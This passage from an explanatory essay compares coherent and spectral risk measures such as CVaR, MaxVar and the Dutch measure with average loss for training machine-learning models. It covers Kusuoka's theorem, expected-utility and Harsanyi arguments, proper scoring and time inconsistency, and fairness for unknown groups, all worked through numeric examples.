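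Conversely, subadditivity and positive homogeneity make ρ the upper envelope of the linear functions that never exceed it, just as a bowl-shaped curve is the upper edge of its tangent lines. Each of these functions is a weighted sum of the losses. Monotonicity keeps the weights nonnegative, and translation invariance makes them sum to one, so they are probabilities.

Kania notes that for a finite sample the axioms already imply continuity. With infinitely many possible outcomes, the usual continuity condition is the Fatou property. It requires that if a bounded sequence of losses converges, the risk of the limit must not exceed the lower limit of the risks of the losses in the sequence.

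Choosing the model whose expected loss is lowest under the worst distribution in a stated set is called distributionally robust optimisation. Minimising a coherent measure is therefore always a problem of this kind, and the choice of measure is the choice of a set:

| Measure | Distributions in the set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | The original one | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | No weight above five times the original | 6.0 | 3.5 |
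| Maximum | All | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Worst group average | Equal weights on persons 9 and 10, or on persons 1 to 8 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Chi-squared ball of size 1 | Those with $N\sum_i (q_i - 1/N)^2 \le 1$ | 4.68 | 3.06 |

The worst group average is coherent, but it isn't law-invariant, because its set of weightings depends on who belongs to the minority. Protecting the worst-served groups and protecting the worst-off individuals are therefore the same kind of optimisation with different sets of weightings.

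The most common approach is to include every distribution within some distance of the data, as the chi-squared ball does. For both models, the largest average loss over this ball is the mean plus one standard deviation. In the last section, the same formula gave a premium of 120 for a risk that could never cost more than 100. The ball gives 100 for that risk, because reaching 120 would take a negative probability on the outcome in which nothing is lost, and the ball contains only valid probability distributions.

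Fröhlich and Williamson distinguish two reasons for using such a set. Sometimes the developer doesn't know the population. In other cases the developer has one distribution in mind but deliberately adds alternatives, either from risk aversion or because the sample may not be quite right. They call the second case "hallucinated ambiguity". The calculation is the same in both cases, but the developer has to justify the set differently. A developer worried about a shift has to ask which shifts are plausible, while one who wants to protect the worst-off has to ask how much extra weight they deserve.

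### Weights on ranked losses

For law-invariant measures there is a more direct description. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, studied measures that sort the losses from worst to best and take a weighted sum:

$$\rho_w(L) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k L_{(k)}, \qquad L_{(1)} \ge L_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge L_{(N)}$$

Acerbi proved that a weighted average of ranked losses is coherent exactly when the weights are non-negative, sum to one and never increase as the losses get smaller. Measures that meet these conditions are called spectral risk measures. CVaR, for example, gives equal weight to the worst τN losses and none to the rest. VaR is not coherent because it puts all its weight on a single loss just below the tail and none on the larger losses in the tail.

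An example with two people shows why the weights can't increase as the losses get smaller. Suppose the worse loss gets a weight of 0.4 and the better one 0.6. One source gives the two people losses of 3 and 1, for a risk of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. Another gives them losses of 0 and 1, for a risk of 0.4. The two sources together give them losses of 3 and 2, for a risk of 2.4. This is more than 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, which violates subadditivity.

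If the losses of persons 1 to 8 under model A each rose from 1 to 2, the CVaR at τ = 0.2 would stay at 6, though eight people would be worse off. A spectral measure with positive weight on every rank would rise, and Acerbi recommends such a measure to anyone who objects to CVaR staying the same in such cases.

One such measure is MaxVar, the expected loss of the worse-off of two people drawn at random with replacement. Under model A, the chance that at least one draw is person 10, who has the highest loss, is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so that loss has a weight of 0.19. The weights fall by 0.02 for each person after that, down to 0.01 for the best-off. MaxVar is 10 × 0.19 + 2 × 0.17 + 1 × 0.64 = 2.88 for A and 2.70 for B, so B is slightly better by this measure.

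Wang's insurance premiums belong to the same family, written in another notation. Wang's function g raises the probabilities of large losses, and the weight on the kth-worst of N losses is g(k/N) − g((k−1)/N). Weights that never increase from the largest loss to the smallest correspond to a concave g.

### Kusuoka's theorem

Every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs. One way to see this is to picture the weights as a staircase and cut it into horizontal slabs. A slab that covers the worst k people equally contributes their average loss, which is the CVaR at τ = k/N. Kania gives the share of the mixture that each slab receives as $\mu_k = k(w_k - w_{k+1})$, with $w_{N+1} = 0$. For MaxVar and model A:

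| k | kth-worst loss | Weight on that loss | Average of the worst k | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.19 | 10.00 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 6.00 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 4.33 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 3.50 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.09 | 2.67 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 | 2.43 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.05 | 2.25 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.03 | 2.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.10 |

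Multiplying the losses by their weights gives 2.88, and so does multiplying the averages by their shares.

Shigeo Kusuoka proved in 2001 that all law-invariant coherent measures come from CVaRs in nearly the same way. With the continuity condition, each one is the largest value over some set M of mixtures:

$$\rho(L) = \sup_{\mu \in M} \int \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L)\, d\mu(\tau)$$

Here μ gives the weight of each tail fraction in the mixture. If a single mixture is enough, the measure is spectral. The theorem applies to continuous populations and, as Vitt and colleagues note, to finite ones whose cases are equally likely.

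The Dutch risk measure, which comes from insurance, raises every below-average loss to the average and then averages again. For model A, the eight losses of 1 become 2, so the measure is (8 × 2 + 2 + 10)/10 = 2.8. For model B it is 2.68. The measure also equals the maximum, over all τ, of (1 − τ) times the mean plus τ times the CVaR of the worst fraction τ of losses. The maximum occurs at any τ between 0.1 and 0.2 for model A and at τ = 0.3 for model B, so the weights in the mixture depend on the model being judged.

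The two measures differ when losses accumulate. Models A and B never rank two of the ten people in opposite orders. If each person bore both losses, MaxVar would be 2.88 + 2.70 = 5.58, the sum of the separate figures. The Dutch measure would be 5.42, less than 2.8 + 2.68 = 5.48, as if the losses partly offset each other, even though person 10 is worst off under both models. Among law-invariant coherent measures, only the spectral ones and a few limiting cases, such as the maximum, always equal the sum of the separate figures when losses rise and fall together.

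Kusuoka's theorem also implies that every law-invariant coherent measure lies between the average and the maximum loss, because each CVaR does, and so do mixtures of CVaRs and the largest of several mixtures. Any such measure therefore gives model A a value between 2 and 10, and model B a value between 2.4 and 4. A coherent measure that is not law-invariant can fall below the average. For example, the average over persons 1 to 8 alone is coherent, and it gives model A a value of 1.

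It also follows that if one model has a lower CVaR than another at every τ, it is better under every law-invariant coherent measure, so the choice among these measures doesn't change the ranking. The choice matters for models A and B because their CVaRs cross at τ = 0.6.

### Upper previsions

Risk measures are closely related to a theory of probability that the statistician Peter Walley developed in 1991 for people who can't honestly state one precise probability for an event. Such a person charges one price to take on a risk and pays a lower price to get rid of it. Walley called these the upper and lower prevision.

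Pelessoni and Vicig (2001) showed in *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions* that a coherent risk measure is a special case of a coherent upper prevision. They interpret the risk of a position as the lowest payment for which someone would agree to take it on. Suppose someone is about to become one of the ten people, chosen at random, under model A. If they use CVaR at τ = 0.2, they would want at least 6 to accept this and would pay up to 1, the average over the best-off fifth, to avoid it. Under model B the two prices are 3.5 and 2. Someone who uses the average has a single price, 2.0 for A and 2.4 for B. Fröhlich and Williamson treat the gap between the two prices as a measure of how imprecise the person's beliefs are.

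Walley's minimum standard of consistency is that nobody should accept a collection of deals that is certain to lose money. Pelessoni and Vicig show that VaR can fail even this. Suppose a ten-sided die is rolled once, and each of ten contracts costs its holder 1 if its own number comes up. Each contract has a 10% chance of a loss, so its VaR at τ = 0.2 is 0. Somebody who prices by VaR will therefore take on all ten for almost nothing, even though one of them is certain to cost 1. Pricing by CVaR gives 0.5 per contract, or 5 for all ten, which more than covers the loss.

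The usual way to repair a measure that meets the minimum standard but isn't coherent is what Walley called the natural extension. It lowers the measure's values only as much as coherence requires. Fröhlich and Williamson show that the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula repairs the cruder measure $E[L_+]/\tau$ in this way. The cruder measure averages the losses, counting negative ones as zero, and divides by the tail fraction. At τ = 0.2 it gives 5 for a guaranteed loss of 1, and 10 for model A. Minimising over t lowers these values to 1 and 6, which are the CVaRs.

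Pelessoni and Vicig stress that none of this requires a probability distribution. Walley's theory starts from prices and derives a set of distributions from them. Machine-learning developers usually start instead from the distribution of the training data and then widen it.

### The fundamental function

Fröhlich and Williamson classify law-invariant measures by the value each measure assigns to the simplest harm, in which a share t of people has a loss of 1 and everyone else has a loss of 0. They call this value, as a function of t, the fundamental function φ(t), a term from functional analysis.

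| Measure | φ(t) | t = 0.01 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | t | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| MaxVar, Dutch measure | 2t − t² | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | 5t, up to 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Maximum | 1 for every t above 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a model wrongly rejects one loan applicant in ten, and a wrongful rejection counts as a loss of 1 and any other decision as 0, the average loss is 0.1 and the CVaR over the worst 20% of losses is 0.5. If the model wrongly rejects half of all applicants, the CVaR is 1, the same as if it wrongly rejected everybody.

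The slope of φ at zero is the largest factor by which the measure can inflate a rare harm. It is 1 for the average, 2 for MaxVar and 5 for this CVaR. If losses are never negative, a law-invariant coherent measure is at most this slope times the average loss, so MaxVar is at most twice the average. Wang's premium with g(u) = u^0.87 has no such limit, because its slope at zero is infinite. It multiplies the weight of a harm to one person in a million by about six, and the weight of a rarer harm by more.

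MaxVar and the Dutch measure have the same φ, 2t − t², but give model A different values, 2.88 and 2.8. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for any concave φ without a jump at zero, the spectral measure is the most pessimistic of the law-invariant coherent measures with that φ. For 2t − t², the Dutch measure is the most optimistic. The differences between measures with this φ are small, within a factor of 4/3 when losses are non-negative. CVaR is the only law-invariant coherent measure with its φ. A developer who decides that a harm's weight should be five times the share of people affected, until that share reaches a fifth of the population, and should not grow after that has therefore chosen CVaR at τ = 0.2 for all losses.

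The function also shows how sensitive a measure is to changes in the population. Suppose losses range from 0 to 10, and one person in a hundred goes from a loss of 0 to 10 while everyone else stays at 0. The average rises by 0.1, MaxVar by 0.2, CVaR at τ = 0.2 by 0.5 and the maximum by 10. Kania proves that, on this range, no other change that moves losses by 0.1 on average can shift these measures further. Kania also proves that if φ jumps at zero, as it does for the maximum, no estimator is uniformly reliable over all distributions on a bounded range, however large the sample.

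The axioms don't determine which weights φ to use. Acerbi found that purely financial arguments don't favour any one set of weights, and regarded the weights as an expression of the investor's attitude to risk. Averaging several measures, or taking the largest of them, still leaves a choice to make. Fröhlich and Williamson show that the legitimate ways of combining measures are about as varied as the measures themselves.

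## The case for keeping the average

A developer who keeps the average has no weights to choose, but its defenders don't rest their case on convenience.

### Total harm over many cases

Suppose a hospital uses a model for 10,000 patients. The total loss is 10,000 times the average, so the model with the lowest average does the least total harm. If the patients resemble the ten people in the earlier example, the total loss is about 20,000 under model A and 24,000 under model B.

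Repetition also makes the total predictable. If the cases are independent, the average loss over a long run will almost certainly be close to the expected loss, by the law of large numbers. Even someone who dislikes bad outcomes then has little reason to prefer B. For one patient drawn at random, CVaR at τ = 0.2 is 6 under A and 3.5 under B. For the total loss over 100 independent patients, CVaR at the same τ is about 239 under A and 249 under B, so A is now better by this measure.

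In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson examines a general version of this argument, which supporters use against any theory that permits risk aversion. A donor can pay for surgery that cures one person of blindness, or fund a campaign that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The campaign cures 1.01 people on average, but a cautious donor might still choose the surgery. If this choice comes up 10,000 times, always choosing the surgery cures 10,000 people, and always choosing the campaign cures about 10,100, give or take 1,000. Even a donor who values n cures at ln(n + 1), so that each extra cure matters less than the one before, should pick the campaign every time. This assumes that the donor chooses the best plan for the whole sequence and sticks to it.

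Wilkinson replies that risk-averse and risk-neutral choices often still differ in the long run. They can differ when the options have equal expected values, when the stakes are unusually high, or when few decisions remain. Under some attitudes to risk, they agree only after a very long run. A donor who uses the rule behind MaxVar values a plan at the expected result of the worse of two independent tries. This donor would value the 10,000 campaigns at about 9,530 cures. (Wilkinson gives 10,100 for this rule, but that is the expected value.) The donor would prefer the campaigns only after about 320,000 repetitions.

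For machine learning, a more basic problem is that the losses usually fall on different people. The hospital sees 10,000 cases, but person 10 has only one, and other patients' good results don't make up for a bad result in that case. It is also doubtful that the losses are independent, since one flawed model can make the same mistake in thousands of cases at once.

### Aversion belongs in the loss

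The average has a different defence that applies even to a single decision. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms ranks uncertain prospects by the average of some number attached to each outcome. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
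- Transitivity: rankings carry through a chain, so if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, P is at least as good as R.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gambles between the best and the worst are better than the middle one and others are worse.

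The numbers being averaged come from the person's own choices. Suppose somebody is indifferent between a certain loss of 2 and a gamble with a 20% chance of losing 4 and an 80% chance of losing 1. Squaring the losses reproduces this judgement, because the gamble's average squared loss is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4, which equals the square of the certain loss. A developer who wants to respect this judgement should minimise the average squared loss.

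The squares already include the person's aversion to large losses, so applying a tail measure to them counts that aversion twice. Suppose model E gives nine people a loss of 1 and one person a loss of 4, while model F gives all ten a loss of 2. Under E the chance of losing 4 is 10%, half the most this person would accept, so they would rather be a random person under E. The average squared loss is also lower for E, at 2.5 compared with 4 for F. But the CVaR of the squared losses at τ = 0.2 is 8.5 for E and 4 for F. Minimising it would therefore select F, contrary to the preference the squares were meant to represent.

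Whether this argument succeeds depends on the axioms, and many people's choices violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |

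Most people take the riskier option in the first choice and the safer one in the second. No set of utilities fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 10% of the utility of $5 million is more than 11% of the utility of $1 million, and the second implies that it is less.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of a 2013 book by the philosopher Lara Buchak, distinguishes three responses. One can reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the conflict disappears. Buchak rejects the theory and replaces it with risk-weighted expected utility. With the possible utilities ordered from worst, u₁, to best, uₙ, the value of a prospect is

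$$\mathrm{REU} = u_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{n} r\big(P(U \ge u_j)\big)\,(u_j - u_{j-1})$$

The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², small chances of doing well count for much less. Anyone who uses this second function and values $5 million at between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million will make both of the usual Allais choices.

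With r(p) = p², Buchak's formula is MaxVar applied to gains instead of losses. Fröhlich and Williamson count Buchak among those who independently rediscovered spectral risk measures, so a defence of Buchak's theory is also a defence of weighting losses by rank.

Part of that defence is that people can be cautious for two different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of having some coffee. Expected utility theory has to describe both with the same curved utility function, even though the second person values every cup equally.

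A developer who curves the loss function to express moderate caution about small losses may also create absurd caution about large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount.

Defenders of the average usually reply by redescribing the outcomes. They say that getting nothing after giving up a certain million includes regret, which makes it worse than simply getting nothing. But with enough redescription, the axioms rule out almost no choices. Defenders also reply that Buchak's theory applies to a person's whole prospects, in which no million is ever entirely safe, and that with enough background risk it no longer yields the Allais choices. I think neither side has a decisive argument, but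 double-counting is a real danger whenever the loss function already reflects how bad each outcome is. Most loss functions in machine learning don't reflect this, because engineers choose them for other reasons.

### Harsanyi's theorem

So far the argument has concerned one person's uncertain prospects. The economist John Harsanyi extended it to many people in 1955. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, the theorem assumes that:

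- each person's ranking of prospects, by how good they are for that person, satisfies the expected-utility axioms;
- the moral ranking of prospects satisfies them too;
- if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall (a principle called ex-ante Pareto).

It follows that one prospect is morally better than another exactly when the sum of everyone's utilities is higher. For a fixed population, this is the same as ranking by the average. To put everyone on a common scale, the argument must also assume impartiality, meaning that it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. This assumes that it makes sense to compare the well-being of different people.

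An example with two people and a fair coin shows why the harms add up. One policy harms both Ann and Bob if the coin lands heads, and neither if it lands tails. Another harms only Ann on heads and only Bob on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of harm under either policy, so by ex-ante Pareto the two policies are equally good. Since the moral ranking also uses expected values, and harming neither person has zero badness, the badness of harming both must equal the badness of harming Ann alone plus the badness of harming Bob alone.

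Suppose each harm counts as 1, and each outcome is instead judged by the worse of the two people's losses, averaged over the coin toss. The first policy, which harms both people or neither, then averages 0.5, and the second, which always harms exactly one, averages 1. Raising the first policy's chance of harming both to 55% only increases its average to 0.55, so it still ranks as better, although each person now runs a higher risk than under the second. Harsanyi's defenders object that this overrides the interests of everyone affected. The usual reply is that the first policy has the merit of never leaving one person worse off than the other. Some philosophers therefore apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes, not to prospects.

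People may also disagree about the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler note that several authors have found Harsanyi's kind of aggregation impossible when beliefs differ, but they recover it by adapting the Pareto condition. Society's beliefs are then a weighted combination of individual beliefs. A developer who uses one data set for everybody avoids the problem only if the people affected would accept its frequencies as their own probabilities.

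The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities need not measure well-being, so their sum need not measure total well-being. For example, suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, total utility is about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Someone can therefore accept the theorem and still care how well-being is distributed. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) argue against Sen that the theorem is still relevant to utilitarianism.

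The theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. A society that is risk-neutral about well-being must be neutral about how well-being is distributed, and one that is averse to risk must give priority to the worse off. In machine learning, this permits averaging a curved loss, such as the squared losses above, which already gives extra weight to large losses. It rules out weighting one person's loss by whether other people's losses are larger or smaller, as CVaR does.

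Harsanyi also argued for the average by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being anyone. The philosopher John Rawls started from a similar idea but concluded that such a person should focus on the worst-off position.

### True probabilities

The average has an advantage for models that produce probabilities. A loss function is strictly proper if only the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. Squared error and the logarithmic loss used to train language models are both strictly proper. Training on the average of such a loss pushes a model towards the true frequencies.

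Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, recorded as outcome 1, and the rest don't, recorded as 0. A model must give every patient the same forecast q, and its loss on each patient is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, which is (1 − q)² for the sick and q² for the healthy.

| Forecast q | Average loss | CVaR, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
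| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

The average loss is lowest when the forecast q equals the true frequency, 0.1. For any forecast below 0.5, the worst tenth of losses all belong to sick patients, so CVaR is (1 − q)², which falls as q rises. Above 0.5, healthy patients have the larger losses, and CVaR is q², which rises with q. CVaR is therefore lowest at 0.5, five times the true frequency. Using this forecast, a doctor who treats everyone whose risk is above 30% would treat the whole population.

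A larger τ reduces the distortion but does not remove it. The best forecast is 0.1/τ, capped at 0.5, so it is 0.2 at τ = 0.5 and reaches the cap at τ = 0.2. At τ = 0.5 the tail objective can at most double a case's weight, and doubling the weight of every sick patient raises the frequency of the disease to 20%. The forecast is therefore accurate for a sicker population than the original one.

Löhr and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the true probabilities are no longer the best forecast when some but not all outcomes have losses above the CVaR threshold. In their example, the true probabilities of two outcomes are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is logarithmic and the threshold is 0.5. The best forecast is about 0.61 and 0.39. A forecast of 0.61 brings the loss on the likelier outcome down to the threshold, and reducing it further has no benefit, so the remaining probability goes to the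 less likely outcome. *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (2022) shows the effect in a trained model. Under CVaR at τ = 0.05, the model gave probabilities of around 0.5 to every input in a simple two-class problem.

A developer can avoid the distortion by training the forecasts on the average loss and applying a risk measure afterwards, when deciding how to act on them. This keeps the probabilities usable for people with different attitudes to risk. But curving the loss, as the expected-utility argument recommends, also distorts the forecasts, as CVaR does. If the developer squares the squared error to penalise large misses more, the best forecast in the disease example becomes 0.32. The two defences of the average therefore conflict unless the developer uses separate losses to train forecasts and judge decisions.

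True probabilities also hold only for the population that produced the data. If the disease is more common where the hospital uses the model, a forecast of 0.1 is too low. But a forecast of 0.5 has a lower average squared error than a forecast of 0.1 only if the rate exceeds 30%, three times the original, so the tail objective overcorrects for smaller increases.

Löhr and colleagues respond by collecting all the probabilities that are plausible for a given input, based on the evidence. The set is larger when few training examples resemble that input. Their method then chooses the forecast that does best under the worst distribution in the set, and it can combine this with CVaR. Without CVaR, if the plausible range for the disease were 5% to 30%, the method would forecast 30%. The developer must then support the range with evidence, which makes it easier to defend than a τ chosen by judgement.

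A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, published in 1961, supports this kind of caution. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 balls in unknown proportions. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour comes out. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability for each colour can explain this, because someone who is indifferent between the colours in the second urn must give each a probability of 50%, the same as in the first. The preference can be explained if people consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected payoff. If the second urn might hold anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls, that payoff is $30 for either colour, against $50 for the first urn.

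Fröhlich and Williamson regard Ellsberg's urns as a serious challenge to the rule that a rational person must use a single probability distribution. They contrast the second urn, where doubt about the probabilities arises naturally, with a developer who adds such doubt deliberately because the training sample may not exactly match the true population. Because Ellsberg's choices concern unknown probabilities, they give a developer a reason to guard against plausible errors in the data, but not to give the worst-off extra weight in a population the developer knows well.

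### Adding up across groups and over time

A hospital that knows the average loss and number of patients in each ward can calculate its overall average, but a regulator who receives only each group's CVaR can't calculate the CVaR for everyone. Under model A at τ = 0.2, the CVaR is 1 for persons 1 to 5, 10 for persons 6 to 10, and 6 for all ten. If person 9's loss were 10 instead of 2, both group CVaRs would stay the same, but the overall CVaR would rise to 10.

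The same feature can make decisions inconsistent over time. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have a condition that a free test detects. Patients without it lose nothing under either of two drugs. Of those who have it, drug X gives half a loss of 10 and the rest no loss, while drug Y gives all of them a loss of 9. The hospital uses CVaR at τ = 0.5:

| | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR before the test | 5 | 9 |
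| CVaR after a positive test | 10 | 9 |
| Average before the test | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Average after a positive test | 5 | 9 |

Under its risk measure, the hospital should plan before the test to use drug X. After a positive result it should switch to Y, although it has learnt nothing new about either drug. If it foresees the switch, it has a reason to refuse the free test, because its risk is 5 without the test and 9 with it. Under the average loss, X is the better drug both before the test and after a positive result.

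*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes time inconsistency as a general problem with re-evaluating a fixed tail measure as time passes. VaR has this problem too, although *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) notes that VaR meets some weaker standards of consistency. Time inconsistency is also the most widely discussed worry about Buchak's theory and similar alternatives to expected utility.

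Very few convex, law-invariant risk measures are consistent over time. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) cites a proof that the exponential principle, which Bühlmann used for insurance premiums, is the only kind that also gives a positive risk to every possible loss. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that this result already holds with two time periods. The exponential principle ranks models exactly as the average of $e^{kL}$ does, so it amounts to averaging a curved loss. It approaches the ordinary average as k approaches 0 and the maximum as k grows without limit. These two limits are the only law-invariant coherent measures that are consistent over time.

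Beiglböck and colleagues also show how to avoid the problem by letting the measure depend on when information arrives. The hospital would calculate the CVaR for each test result and then take the CVaR of those figures. Drug X would score 10 and drug Y 9, so the hospital would choose Y both before and after the test. The drawback is that the test doubles X's score from 5 to 10, even though the same patients suffer the same losses. This method also favours Y, whose average loss is almost twice as high as X's.

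The more common solution is to commit to a plan at the start. Noguer i Alonso and Al-Fallouji (2026), in *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following*, do this for investment portfolios and write that almost all applied work on controlling CVaR does the same. A hospital that did this would choose drug X before seeing any test results, and its doctors would then have to give X to patients who tested positive, for whom drug Y has the lower CVaR.

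## The case for weighting the worst individual losses

Defenders of the average tell a developer who wants to give large losses more weight to change the loss function. Fröhlich and Williamson, who released their paper in 2022 and published it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024, change the aggregator instead. Training then looks for the model f that minimises

$$\rho\big(\ell(f(X),Y)\big)$$

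where X is the input, Y the correct answer, ℓ the loss function and ρ a coherent risk measure in place of the expectation. Each person's loss enters separately, so the developer needs no list of groups.

Fröhlich and Williamson prefer spectral measures, mainly because a developer can read the weights on the ranked losses directly as an attitude to risk. They also point out that economists, actuaries and philosophers arrived at this family independently, and they take this as a sign that it is well founded.

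### Why the average may not be enough

One reason is that the training data may not resemble the cases the model is later used on. Fröhlich and Williamson give the example of a self-driving car that is trained on mostly snow-free roads and then has to drive in snow. CVaR at τ = 0.2 allows for any kind of case becoming up to five times as common, so if 2% of the training cases involve snow, it covers a shift to a population in which 10% do. If no training case involves snow, it offers no protection against this shift. Löhr and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, noting that when the estimated distribution is wrong, the true one may lie outside the set that CVaR guards against.

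Another reason is that some failures are catastrophic, for instance in medicine or robot control, though a tail measure gives only limited protection against them. Suppose a treatment model gives one patient in a million a loss of 1,000 and everyone else a loss of 0. The average loss is 0.001 and the CVaR at τ = 0.01 is 0.1. The disaster has a hundred times as much weight in the CVaR as in the average, but a developer could still accept it in exchange for slightly lower losses elsewhere in the tail, unless they used the maximum loss instead.

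The reason with the strongest mathematical support is that weighting the worst individual losses can protect groups without the developer having to identify them. A company that runs a speech recogniser rarely knows its users' accents, and a regulator may forbid it to base decisions on group membership. Even a developer with full records may not know which combination of age, income and origin matters.

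### The guarantee for unknown groups

CVaR at τ is an upper limit on the average loss of every group that makes up at least a share τ of the population. To prove this, take a group G with a share p ≥ τ and any threshold t:

$$E[L \mid G] \;\le\; t + E[(L-t)_+ \mid G] \;\le\; t + \frac{1}{p}E[(L-t)_+] \;\le\; t + \frac{1}{\tau}E[(L-t)_+]$$

No loss is larger than t plus its excess over t, so the group's average loss is at most t plus its average excess. The group's total excess can't be more than the whole population's, so its average excess is at most the population's average excess divided by p. Replacing p with the smaller number τ can only raise this bound. The final expression is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula before minimisation over t. The inequality holds for every t, and the smallest value of the expression is the CVaR, so the group's average loss is at most the CVaR.

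Under model B, persons 1 to 7 have a loss of 2, persons 8 and 9 a loss of 3, and person 10 a loss of 4. The CVaR at τ = 0.2 is 3.5, and none of the 1,013 possible groups of two or more people has a higher average loss. Person 10 together with person 8 or person 9 reaches that maximum. Person 10 alone has a loss of 4, but the bound only covers groups that make up at least a fifth of the population, and one person is a tenth.

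The guarantee weakens gradually for groups smaller than τ. If losses are never negative, a group half as large as τ can average at most twice the CVaR, because adding people until the group reaches τ can at most halve its average. This gives a limit of 7 on person 10's loss, which is valid but not very informative.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) also lets the developer name the attributes that matter. The method estimates the expected loss of people who share those attributes, then takes the CVaR of these estimates, so a single unlucky outcome counts for less. The paper shows why this is needed with a model that predicts the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin. The model's errors differ sharply between groups defined by age and race together, which isn't visible when age and race are examined separately.

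### Users who leave

Six years before Fröhlich and Williamson's journal article, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of guarantee against a problem that builds up over time. A speech recogniser can have high overall accuracy and still make many errors on minority accents. Some speakers with those accents stop using it, so the next version trains on less of their speech and makes even more errors for those who remain.

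In the model, the higher a group's average loss, the smaller the share of its users who stay, and a fixed number of new users joins every round. The developer then retrains on the current users. In one example, half the users need the answer −1 and half need +1. The system gives everyone the same number, and the loss is the squared distance from what the user needs. While the groups are equal in size, answering 0 gives the lowest average loss. Everyone then has a loss of 1, and about 37% of users stay.

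This balance is unstable. If chance makes the +1 group 1% larger than usual and the other group 1% smaller, retraining moves the answer to 0.01, which lowers the larger group's loss to about 0.98 and raises the smaller group's to about 1.02. After the next departures and arrivals, the imbalance is about 10% bigger, and it keeps growing until the system gives the larger group exactly what it needs. Minimising CVaR at τ = 0.5 would keep the answer at 0 as long as each group made up more than a quarter of the users, because moving in either direction would raise the largest losses.

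Hashimoto and colleagues used a chi-squared ball instead of CVaR. They set its size to (1/a − 1)², where a is the smallest group's share of users, so a = 0.2 gives a size of 16. For ten people, a ball of size 9 or more contains every reweighting, so their limit for model B is the maximum loss, 4, compared with 3.5 from CVaR. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, training on the average loss usually caused one group's accuracy to collapse after about 300 rounds, while their method kept it at around 80%.

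Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocompletion on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained ten simple systems, using two objectives and five mixtures of the dialects, and 1,000 paid participants each retyped ten tweets with one of them. From the participants' survey answers, the researchers estimated that the robust objective would raise the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. The majority's figures would fall slightly. The researchers simulated the later rounds from the survey rather than observing whether people left. The participants' comments suggest that completed slang mattered more to them than it did in the training loss, so part of the gain may not come from the mechanism in the theory.

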